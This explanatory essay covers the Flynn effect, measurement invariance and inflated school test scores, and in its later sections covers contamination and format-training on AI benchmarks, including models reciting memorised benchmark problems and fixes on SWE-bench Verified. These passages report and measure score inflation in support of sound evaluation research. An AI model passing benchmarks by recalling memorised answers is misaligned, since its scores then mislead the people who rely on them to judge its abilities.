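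Two features of the design limit what the 3.1 points can mean. The researchers studied shifts in intercepts without first testing their assumption that the loadings were the same in every generation. They also let only one subtest at a time depart from its loading, so the other ten still had to rise together in the model, even though most did not. The estimated gain in general ability is therefore a compromise between subtests that rose quickly and subtests that hardly rose.

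The estimated rise in general ability depends on which subtest we trust. If we trust Vocabulary and its loading is 0.8, its gain of 1.1 points implies a rise of about 1.3 points a decade. If we trust Coding, the rise was more than 5 points. The Louisville data are good evidence that later-born children did better across a wide range of tasks, but they do not establish how much of the improvement was in general ability.

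### Questions that age

Researchers who have the answers to individual questions can look for what caused an intercept to shift. A question has item bias, also called differential item functioning, if two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. In *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Fuchs (2025) repeats an example from Wicherts. More people could define "terminate" after the film *The Terminator* came out, and fewer could define "Kremlin" after *Gremlins*, although nobody's verbal ability had changed.

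A few such questions can change an IQ score substantially. Suppose a vocabulary test has 40 words, ten of which have gone out of use since the publisher collected the norms. Someone who would once have had a 73 percent chance of knowing each of the ten now has a 50 percent chance, and so gets 2.3 fewer right answers on average. If the norm group's standard deviation was 6 right answers, the person's score on this test falls by almost 6 IQ points.

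In 2015 Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that French scores on the Wechsler adult test had fallen, and some took this as a sign that the French were becoming less intelligent. Corentin Gonthier and his colleagues later traced the decline to the parts of the test that depend on cultural knowledge. Some of the words and facts had aged, so those questions had become harder for people of the same ability. Fuchs describes this as a drift in the questions rather than a decline in the population's ability.

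People who no longer know an old word have lost some knowledge. As with the men who scored higher on general knowledge, the difference in scores is real if the test is meant to measure that knowledge, but it is a bias if the test is meant to measure verbal ability.

Drift of this kind also affects Flynn's method, in which the same people take an old and a new edition of a test. If the old edition contains dated words, today's test-takers score too low on it, and the comparison understates how much people have gained. This may partly explain the small decline in general knowledge between the last two editions of the American adult test.

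To find biased questions, researchers compare people from different generations who have the same estimated ability, and look for questions on which one generation still does better. The estimate has to come from the other questions, so the method works only if most of those are unbiased. If every word on a vocabulary test had become equally obscure, no question would stand out, and the whole drop in scores would look like a fall in ability.

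### A fall in Germany and a rise in Vienna

Some comparisons do pass tests of measurement invariance. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) studied 19,474 German school students, nearly all of them 15 or 16 years old. The students took a 16-question reasoning test alongside the international PISA assessment in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Each question showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and students got credit only if they chose both of the next two figures correctly.

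Going from the least to the most restrictive model lowered the CFI from 0.968 to 0.964, well within the usual limit, so even strict invariance held. Scores fell by 0.38 standard deviations, and estimated ability by 0.34. Over the ten years, that is a loss of 5.7 or 5.1 IQ points. (The paper gives 5.2 and 4.7 points a decade, because it counts 2012 to 2022 as eleven years.)

Oberleiter and colleagues conclude that the students' ability had changed and that the test had not. This is less certain because students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022, and almost three-quarters of the fall in estimated ability came between 2012 and 2018. The researchers argue that invariance rules out an effect of the format, but it only rules out an effect on some questions more than others. If reading figures on a screen made all the questions harder to about the same degree, estimated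 ability would fall and the model would still fit well. The comparison between 2018 and 2022 is safer because both tests were on computers. It shows a loss of 1.4 points in four years, which is real evidence of a decline, but a much smaller one.

Fuchs found the opposite trend on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices. He compared German-speaking norm groups from 2001, 2011 and 2018 with a sample he and his colleagues tested in Vienna in 2024 and early 2025.

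| Year | People | Average age | Average score out of 60 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 275 | 43.6 | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| 2011 | 320 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 340 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 7.7 |
| 2024 | 288 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 6.0 |

The overall gain was 4.0 IQ points a decade, close to the traditional rate for reasoning tests, though all of it came after 2011. Strict invariance held here too, with the CFI falling from 0.981 to 0.978. But Fuchs could check only 30 of the 60 puzzles, because at least 90 percent of people solved each of the others, which left too little variation to analyse. With about 300 people in each group, he could also have missed modest shifts in single puzzles. These limits may be why he did not find the uneven gains that Fox and Mitchum found between people born about fifty years apart.

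The most recent part of the gain, a rise in estimated ability of 6.6 IQ points between 2018 and 2024, is too fast to be a difference between generations. Both samples included adults from their teens to their eighties, so most of the birth years in one were also in the other. Either adults became much better at matrices within six years, or the samples differed in some other way. The 2018 group was seven years older on average, and older people tend to score lower on reasoning tests. The 2024 volunteers were unpaid and responded to flyers, Facebook groups and Reddit posts, which may have attracted people who like puzzles. The comparison between 2001 and 2024 is sounder because Fuchs matched those two samples for age, sex and education, but matching cannot remove differences in enthusiasm for puzzles.

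In both tests, people look for the rule behind a set of geometric figures. Yet according to these studies, ability on one fell by about 5 points after 2012, while ability on the other rose by almost 13 after 2011. Both studies suggest that modern life rewards some kinds of reasoning and neglects others. Oberleiter and colleagues speculate that teenagers with smartphones spend less time on maps and puzzles, and Fuchs adds that the two tests may draw on abilities that respond to different demands. That is possible, but it would be remarkable for a cultural change to push such similar skills so far apart within a decade. The switch to computers in Germany, the recruitment of volunteers in Vienna, and the difference between schoolchildren and adults are simpler explanations for at least part of the gap.

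Even without these problems, neither study could show whether general intelligence changed, because each tested invariance only between questions of a single puzzle type. A gain in the matrix-specific skill that Gignac identified could raise success on all the puzzles and leave them invariant, without any change in g.

### Jensen's correlation

Before these methods became common, most researchers used a shortcut, Arthur Jensen's method of correlated vectors. It calculates the correlation between the subtests' loadings on g and the gains on them. A strong positive correlation is supposed to show that the gains are on g. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) count results from this method among their main evidence that Flynn effect gains are not on g.

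The findings conflict. In 2001 Roberto Colom and his colleagues reported a positive correlation in Spain. Two years later, Olev Must and his colleagues found almost no correlation in Estonia. Wicherts and colleagues then included the Estonian data in their study. Some disagreement is likely with so few subtests. With 11 subtests, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

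The method's main fault is that it can miss a real rise in g, and more data would not fix that. The three subtests from the worked example show how this happens. Their loadings were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their gains were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.90. The correlation between loadings and gains is −0.82, which on Jensen's reading would mean that the gains had nothing to do with g. In fact the factor had risen by half a standard deviation, but the large gain on the subtest with the lowest loading made the correlation negative.

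The correlation can also wrongly suggest that the factor rose. Gains of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 on the same subtests correlate perfectly with the loadings, because both fall by equal steps, but the gains are far from proportional to the loadings. If a rise in the factor had produced the gain of 0.50 on the first subtest, the other two should have gained 0.44 and 0.38. A correlation shows only whether two lists rise and fall together. The intercept test is better because it also checks whether the gains are the right size.

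Some researchers instead test whether the correlations among subtests have weakened over time. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* (2024) reports that they have, and treats this as a cause of recent falls in scores. The idea is that people increasingly specialise, so being good at one thing predicts less well whether they are good at another. But correlations describe how people's results vary around the averages. They can weaken whether the averages rise, fall or stay the same, so a weaker correlation cannot by itself lower an average score. Specialisation might cause both the weaker correlations and the lower scores, but its effect on scores would have to be shown separately.

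### Are the gains hollow?

Jensen called gains that are not on g "hollow". He thought people had become better at certain subtests without becoming more intelligent. Some evidence from outside the standard batteries supports this view. Beaujean (2014) lists reaction times and the reasoning tasks that Jean Piaget devised for children among the measures that have shown little or no Flynn effect.

Flynn replied with a comparison to the decathlon. People who sprint well tend to do well at hurdles and the high jump too, so a factor analysis of the ten events would produce a general athletic factor. Suppose the public becomes obsessed with sprinting, and young athletes train mainly for it. Over a generation, sprint times improve greatly, hurdling improves a little and the high jump does not improve. These gains do not match the events' loadings on the general factor, but the athletes do run faster.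 The factor describes how performance in different events correlates among athletes at one point in time, so it does not determine which events a society will care about thirty years later.

Fuchs gives a version of the analogy, from recent Austrian research, that also covers declines. A decathlete who concentrates on the long jump gains points at first. As further training brings smaller and smaller improvements, losses in the neglected events may outweigh them, and the total falls. The athlete has specialised rather than declined in general athletic ability. This could explain a falling total score such as Norway's, but it explains a fall in one particular ability less well. Oberleiter and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation alone would be expected to raise scores on their reasoning test.

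Giangrande and colleagues found gains that did not match the pattern expected from g, but they reject the word "hollow" for two reasons. First, they argue that g is not the same thing as intelligence. If abilities are correlated because they strengthen each other, as mutualism holds, they can improve at different rates and people can still have become more capable. Second, they borrow a point from Flynn and his co-authors that harm to the brain does not follow g loadings either. Nobody calls the losses from iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome and head injuries hollow, although these conditions lower some subtest scores more than the loadings imply and others less.

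The comparison with brain damage shows that a change can matter without being on g, but it doesn't show that the Flynn gains were important. Doctors take a head injury seriously because the patient struggles to work, remember appointments or follow a conversation, and the test scores only help to describe the problem. Comparable evidence for the Flynn effect would show that later generations can do more in school, at work or in daily life because of whatever raised their scores.

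Jensen's narrower point, that a difference in total IQ between generations does not measure a difference in general ability, is better supported. It holds in the Norwegian data and the five data sets that Wicherts and colleagues examined, and the Louisville study does little to change that. Someone who scored 115 in 1990 on 1950 norms did not necessarily have the same abilities as someone who scored 115 in 1950. The later person was probably better at matrices and may have been no better at vocabulary.

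## How preparation for a test raises scores more than skill

The Dutch recruits who scored so well on matrix tests in 1982 had not studied for them. But schools prepare pupils for the tests that officials and newspapers use to judge schools, and AI developers prepare models for the benchmarks that customers use to compare models. This preparation can raise scores within a year or two. Part of the rise may be real learning, and the rest is score inflation, the amount by which scores rise more than the skill they are supposed to measure.

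### Three ways to do better

Test-takers can raise their scores by knowing the questions, by knowing the format, or by learning the subject. The format is everything predictable about a test apart from the specific questions, including the wording of problems, the form of the answers, and which topics come up every year or never. For example, a pupil who can subtract only when the numbers are written one above the other has learned some arithmetic, but also a format.

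The three kinds of improvement look the same on the original test, but new tests can separate them. One is a parallel form, which has new questions built to the same specification and difficulty. Another tests knowledge of the same subject in an unfamiliar way.

| What has improved | Gain on a parallel form | Gain on a test in another format |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the questions | None | None |
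| Knowledge of the format | Full | None |
| Knowledge of the subject | Full | Full |

Suppose a class would have scored the same on all three tests before it began preparing. After a year of preparation, it scores 20 points higher on the original, 14 higher on the parallel form and 5 higher on the test in another format. Of the 20 points, about 6 came from knowing the questions, 9 from knowing the format and 5 from learning the subject. Real gains are harder to divide, because two tests of a subject never cover exactly the same topics, and some knowledge of a format is useful elsewhere.

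### Taking a test twice

The mildest kind of preparation is having taken the test before. In 1984 James Kulik and his colleagues combined 40 studies of practice on aptitude and achievement tests. People who took the identical test again gained 0.42 standard deviations on average (about 6 IQ points), and people who took a parallel form gained 0.23 (about 3.5 points). Roughly half of the 6-point gain seems to come from having seen the questions and the rest from knowing what sort of test it is, since few people learn much of a subject between two sittings.

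*Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), by Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier, is a meta-analysis of 64 test-retest studies with 26,990 participants. It examines whether retest gains are related to the general factor, g, using Jensen's method of correlating each subtest's g loading with the gain on it. The correlation was −1.00, meaning that people gained less on the subtests that depended more strongly on g. The researchers concluded that retest gains contain no g at all, which would explain why they do not carry over to other tests or to performance at school and work.

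They also studied South African students who took Raven's matrices before and after being trained to solve them. Scores rose less on the puzzles that depended more on g (a correlation of −0.39), and low scorers gained more than high scorers. After the training, the puzzles depended less on g.

The conclusion about retesting is plausible, since hardly anyone believes that taking an IQ test makes people more intelligent, but the perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It was corrected for measurement error and other statistical artefacts, and the correlations in the individual studies were less extreme. More importantly, Jensen's method can miss a real rise in g. If familiarity with the test adds most to the subtests with the lowest g loadings, the correlation could be −1.00 even if g also rose.

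The finding about low scorers may partly be a ceiling effect. Also, some people with low first scores were unlucky and would have done better the second time anyway.

### A school district changes its test

Teachers who expect to be judged by a test have months to prepare for it. The classic study of the results is *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991). The researchers studied a large, poor American city district, which they promised not to name. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, until the spring of 1986, and then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

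The district reported results as grade equivalents, in years and tenths of a school year (called "months"). A score of 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in spring. The table gives the median school's score.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district's test changed, then recovered within four years. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 scored about four months lower than pupils had in 1986. Anyone who saw only the district's own reports could have missed this and concluded that its schools had got worse and then improved.

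Ageing norms, which helped put all fifty states above average, also contributed to the first drop, because Test B's norms were seven years newer than Test C's. They cannot explain the difference between the first and last columns, which use the same test and the same norms. When the researchers put the 1990 Test C results on newer norms to compare them fairly with Test B, the median school scored 3.7, about six months below its Test B result.

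The 1986 score was probably inflated too, since the schools were preparing for Test C at the time. The fall of four months therefore doesn't show that children knew less mathematics in 1990. They may have known the same amount in both years and been well prepared for a different test each time.

Some schools had far larger gaps than the median. The highest school median on Test B was 8.4, an eighth-grade score for third-graders, while no school exceeded 5.1 on Test C. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a full year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. The grade scale of Test B stretches out at the top, which exaggerates these extremes.

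Results for individual pupils confirm the gap in mathematics. Among roughly 750 pupils who took both tests in 1990, the median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. In vocabulary, the medians were at the 48th and 35th percentiles. The reading medians differed little, but reading scores on Test B had never recovered after the switch, so there was less of a rise to explain.

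Two further tests help show how pupils had been prepared. A few weeks after the district's testing, Koretz and colleagues gave fewer than 140 pupils a parallel form of Test B. Median scores were within one month, or two percentile points, of those on the district's own form. Other pupils took a test that covered the same content as Test B in a different format, with open questions and questions that had several right answers. Because such questions may be harder, the researchers worked out equivalent scores by giving both tests in two other districts that were not under pressure to raise scores on Test B. After this adjustment, the pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test in mathematics and 7 lower in reading.

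Pupils scored about as well on new questions of the familiar kind but worse when the kind of question changed, which matches the table's prediction for knowledge of a format. The parallel-form result is somewhat uncertain, though, because pupils may have gained a little from practice and lost a little from not caring about a test that didn't count.

### Coaching or cheating?

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, the testing specialist Richard Phelps blames inflated scores on lax security rather than pressure on teachers. Most of the tests behind the report that all fifty states were above average had no formal consequences for anyone. Schools bought, stored, gave and sometimes scored the tests themselves, often with the same questions year after year. In South Carolina, teachers could look through the national test booklets in advance, while the state sealed the booklets for its graduation exam.

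Phelps's own figures are inconclusive. He estimated each state's inflation by subtracting its advantage on a national survey test from its advantage on the commercial one. Inflation was 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in those with tight security, a small difference. In a regression on 20 states, security made no significant difference, and states that also had a high-stakes test had, if anything, less inflation. Phelps calls this a poor test of the security explanation, because states could choose which of their tests to describe in the security survey.

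Phelps also objects that the 1991 study covers one anonymous district and unnamed tests, so nobody can repeat it, and that it doesn't specify the stakes, only that people perceived them as high. He adds that tests from two publishers differ in content, that the curriculum may have changed in four years, and that pupils try harder when a test counts. In a later review, *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, he argues that every high-stakes test whose scores Koretz has called inflated was also poorly secured.

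The parallel form results count against cheating and low motivation as explanations. If teachers had leaked questions or corrected answer sheets, their pupils should have done worse on the parallel form, whose questions nobody had seen, but they did not. Low motivation should also have lowered scores on the parallel form, since it counted for nothing. The objection about content is harder to dismiss, because children who had learned what Test B covers but not what Test C covers might have known as much mathematics as before, only different mathematics. The alternative test was meant to match Test B's content, so its 15-point gap is more telling.

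Later studies compare gains instead of levels. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compares gains on the Texas state test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and its results affected teachers' evaluations. Outside staff give NAEP to samples of pupils, and its results have no consequences for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP.

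This design avoids two of Phelps's objections. Lower effort on NAEP would not affect the gain if pupils tried equally little in both years. And Texas used new questions every year, so schools could not just drill the old ones. But the format and content of the Texas test barely changed, and Klein and colleagues cite reports that teachers there spent an especially large amount of class time preparing for it.

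Phelps can still reply that teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and some may have helped them. Evidence from Chicago gives an idea of how much this could matter. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* describes a statistical method for spotting classrooms with suspicious answers. It was written by the researchers who designed the method, which the city's retests in 2002 strongly supported. Chalkbeat's *As pressure grows to raise scores, how do districts spot cheating?* (2004) reports that the method found substantial manipulation of scores in 1.5 to 4.5 percent of classrooms.

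Even if 4.5 percent of classrooms inflated their scores by a whole standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.045 standard deviations. The gap between the two Texas gains was at least 0.16, and about one classroom in six would have had to inflate its scores by a whole standard deviation to produce it. The estimate comes from Chicago and may not hold for Texas, and a search for strange answer patterns misses less obvious help, such as a few extra minutes. But cheating would have had to be far more common than the best available estimate to explain the whole gap.

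Other studies have found results like the one in Texas. The economist Derek Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, lists several in which scores rose on a high-stakes test but rose less, or not at all, on another test of the same subject. In one of them, Koretz and Sheila Barron found that fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state's test but did not rise on NAEP.

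Neal also explains that publishers find it hard to prevent coaching because teachers can exploit the features that make scores comparable over time. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, publishers need some questions whose difficulty they already know, so in many systems a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's test. They also prefer question styles that have worked well in trials, which makes the next test predictable.

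A larger gain on one test than on another does not by itself prove inflation. *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* (Koretz and Hamilton, 2003) points out that even meaningful gains carry over only partly between tests designed for different purposes, so the comparison is informative only when the disparity is very large. Some of the Texas gains were real. The state's fourth-graders improved in mathematics on NAEP by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend. Another RAND team had praised the state's NAEP progress shortly before, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts.

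A cleaner check puts unfamiliar questions in the high-stakes test itself, so that pupils answer both kinds on the same day, with the same motivation and under the same security. In the first trials of this design, in three grades of mathematics, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar questions was related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation. Teachers who correct answers or allow extra time would raise scores on both kinds of question, so that sort of cheating is unlikely to explain the gap.

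Phelps is probably right that security explains much of what happened with the commercial tests of the 1980s. But tight security only stops pupils from learning the questions, and teachers can still learn the format of last year's test. Phelps doubts that knowing the format raises scores much, and cites a meta-analysis in which coaching for the SAT, the American college admission test, added only 0.09 standard deviations to verbal scores and 0.16 to mathematics scores. But SAT courses are short and their customers already know roughly what the test looks like, whereas a school can reorganise a year of lessons. The benefit of coaching also depends heavily on what there is to learn about the format, as shown by the short video about matrix rules, which raised scores by more than a standard deviation.

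Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that scores can become inflated even when a test is matched to the official curriculum so that teaching to the test means teaching the right things. If the curriculum calls for understanding the area of shapes but the test questions are always about rectangles, teachers can nominally cover the curriculum while spending their time on rectangles.

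### Contamination

A language model can learn a test's questions without anyone intending to cheat. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are posted, often with their answers. People also discuss the questions in forums, copy them into other datasets and translate them. Training data are contaminated if they contain the exact questions or close variants of them.

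Developers try to remove benchmark questions from training data by searching for long strings of identical words, but this misses paraphrases. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small 13-billion-parameter model on reworded benchmark questions that the usual filter would have let through. The model matched the scores of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on several benchmarks.

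Researchers outside a company rarely see its training data, so they look for signs that a model has memorized test problems. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese mathematics model, reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems, but for none of the problems in a set published after the model.

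Such a test is good for showing that a model has seen the questions, but much less useful for measuring how this affected its score. A model may remember a problem it could have solved anyway, or benefit from having seen one it can no longer recite. To estimate the effect, researchers need questions that no model has seen.

### Fresh questions

Researchers write new questions to an old benchmark's specification, check that they are about as hard as the old ones, and give both sets to the same models. This is the design Koretz and his colleagues used for their parallel form, applied to many test-takers at once. If a model's score depended on remembering the old questions, it should be lower on the new ones.

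The first prominent example was GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and his colleagues at the data company Scale AI built in 2024 to resemble an older test, GSM8K. GSM8K has about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, such as working out how much money someone has left after several purchases, and 1,319 of them serve as the test. For GSM1k, people wrote more than a thousand new problems without help from a language model. The researchers matched these to the GSM8K problems in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

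Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Whole model families did worse, including many of the Phi and Mistral models, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that could more easily predict the wording of the old problems, a sign that they had seen it before, also tended to drop more. But even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, so they had also learned a good deal of arithmetic.

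A drop in scores on new questions can also mean that the new questions are harder. Greater difficulty is the more likely cause if every model loses about the same number of points, and contamination is more likely if some models lose much more than others. However, the same increase in difficulty can lower scores by different amounts even among models that had never seen the old questions. In item response theory with a discrimination of 1, making the questions half a unit harder lowers one model's score from 50 to 38 percent but another's only from 95 to 92 percent.

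The remedy is to compare changes in log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. On that scale, if discrimination is about equal for all the questions,

drop for model i = extra difficulty of the new questions + inflation of model i

The first term is the same for every model, so differences between the drops reflect differences in inflation. The design cannot detect inflation that all the models share. If every developer trained on the old benchmark to the same extent, scores would drop just as they would if the new questions were harder.

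On the altered programming tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek's model lost 13.3 points and Kimi's lost 15.8. These losses are close in points, but in log-odds they are 0.63 and 0.89, so Kimi's is about 40 percent larger. With 89 tasks, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the data are not evidence that one model relied on familiarity more than the other.

Another way to allow for difficulty is to compare models with people. *MathArena* (2025), by Mislav Balunović, Jasper Dekoninck and their colleagues, does this with annual mathematics contests. One of these, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has 30 new questions each year, split across two papers, and thousands of strong school students take it. If the students also scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, the questions were probably harder, which would be enough to explain a similar drop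 in the models' scores.

The researchers ranked each model's result against that year's human contestants. Nearly all the models did better on the 2024 contest than their 2025 standing implied, mostly by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by almost 60. The 2024 questions had been online for months when developers trained many of these models, and the researchers conclude that the 2024 results were strongly contaminated.

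This is better evidence than a drop in scores alone, because the human results correct for difficulty. The correction assumes that questions that are hard for students are also hard for models, which is only roughly true, since a long calculation is more of an obstacle for a tired student than for a computer. There are also only thirty questions, and all the models answered the same ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Chance and unusual questions might explain a typical gap of 10 points, but they are very unlikely to explain one of 60.

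### Giving every model the same preparation

Testing a model on new questions in the old format cannot detect score inflation that comes from knowing the format. A model that has practised on a million four-option questions will do well on new ones too. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt call this *Training on the Test Task* in their 2024 paper of that name. They don't regard it as misconduct. Developers reasonably include the kinds of task that people will want done, but they do so to different degrees, so benchmarks compare models with different amounts of preparation.

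The researchers took more than 50 language models, from very small ones to ones with 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They tested them on two benchmarks, the multiple-choice MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models tend to have had more computing power for their training, which improves nearly everything, so the comparison had to hold it constant. In words, their equation is

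accuracy = chance level + slope × (log of training compute above a threshold) + θ × newer + error

The variable "newer" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones, so θ is how much higher a newer model scores than an older one trained with the same computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and about 17 on GSM8K. By itself, this suggests that developers had learned to get much more ability from the same computing power.

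The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K, none of them taken from the tests themselves. After this training, the older models should have caught up if the newer ones had only practised more, but stayed behind if the newer ones were better in some deeper way.

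After the extra training, the newer models' estimated advantage over the older ones was close to zero on both benchmarks, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

Two further checks support the explanation. First, the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, and these outscored the others by about as much as newer models had. Second, they used two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, that evaluators usually score by which answer text a model assigns the highest probability. Old and new models did about equally well under this method. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did better, but the advantage again disappeared after all the models received the same extra training. Both versions required the same knowledge, so the advantage must have come from handling the format.

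The format also affected the model size at which ability seemed to leap suddenly. Small models score about 25 percent on MMLU, the level of guessing, and accuracy begins to rise only above a certain size. After the extra training, it began to rise in much smaller models. These models had already learned some of the answers but could not reliably pick the right letter without that training.

The newer models may still have gained real skill. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems teach mathematics as well as a format, so on GSM8K the common training may have given the older models a skill that the newer ones already had. The experiment shows only that the advantage was easy to acquire. It also holds computing power constant, which leaves out the improvement from larger training runs. And the models date from before most developers trained systems to reason at length, so the estimate of nearly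 zero does not apply to the models of 2026.

Its lasting contribution is the method of giving every model the same practice before a test. Like showing the matrix video to every test-taker, this reduces the differences in scores that come from some already knowing the rules. In a 2025 follow-up, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt trained 61 models on the practice data for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The models' rankings were then much more consistent across benchmarks. But companies that sell access to a model without releasing its files rarely let outsiders retrain it freely, so independent researchers can use this method mainly with open models.

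### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

The well-known benchmark SWE-bench had both faulty questions and contamination. It collects real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the repair, and passes if its fix satisfies automatic tests that it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks, with three experts per task, and released 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. Leading developers then routinely reported their scores on it.

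By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

The first is faulty tests, which make scores too low. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious defects in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution that a correct fix could do without. One task required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things outside the bug report, such as fixes for two other bugs. The remaining 5.1 percent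 had other problems.

The 59.4 percent is a share of the tasks that a strong model had trouble with, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent. If passing those 82 takes luck or inside knowledge, an excellent programmer with neither would score at most 83.6 percent, less than three points above the record.

The second reason is exposure during training, which inflates scores. The projects are public, as are their bug reports, repairs and release notes. To see what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three others over up to 15 turns per task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

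The two faults are worse in combination. A task with an unreasonable test is nearly impossible for a programmer who has only the bug report, but easy for one who remembers the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report does not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a setting around version 4.1. As scores approach the limit set by the faulty tests, solving the remaining tasks depends increasingly on remembering the official fix.

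OpenAI concludes that further gains on the benchmark mostly reflect exposure. Its evidence clearly shows that exposure happened and can help, but not how much it helped, because the company published striking examples without estimating how many points each model gained. A parallel form of the benchmark, with new bug reports from the same projects and properly checked tests, would have provided that estimate. If most of the tasks are sound and a model remembers only some of them, remembering function names can't explain the whole earlier rise from a few percent to 75 percent, and some of that rise reflects skill.

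Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of memorization on that benchmark, and no model had recited a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too, because of broken tasks.

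## Is there a general factor in AI benchmark scores?

A contaminated or badly built benchmark can give misleading scores, but dozens of benchmarks are unlikely to be misleading in the same way. Psychologists give people a battery of subtests for this reason, and researchers have begun to analyse AI benchmarks as if they were such a battery. Models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, more consistently than people do across the subtests of an intelligence test. It is much less clear that a general ability causes this consistency.

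### From a table of scores to a factor

Researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, then look for loadings that could produce those correlations. If the benchmarks share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings on that factor.

Suppose the pairwise correlations among three benchmarks are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fits them exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring the loadings gives the factor's share of each benchmark's variance, which is 81, 64 and 49 percent, or 65 percent on average.

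Many AI researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance. It doesn't separate out error or skills that matter on only one benchmark, so it gives higher figures. For the same three benchmarks, the first component captures 76 percent of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58 percent of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind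 the group's capabilities index and fills the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% |

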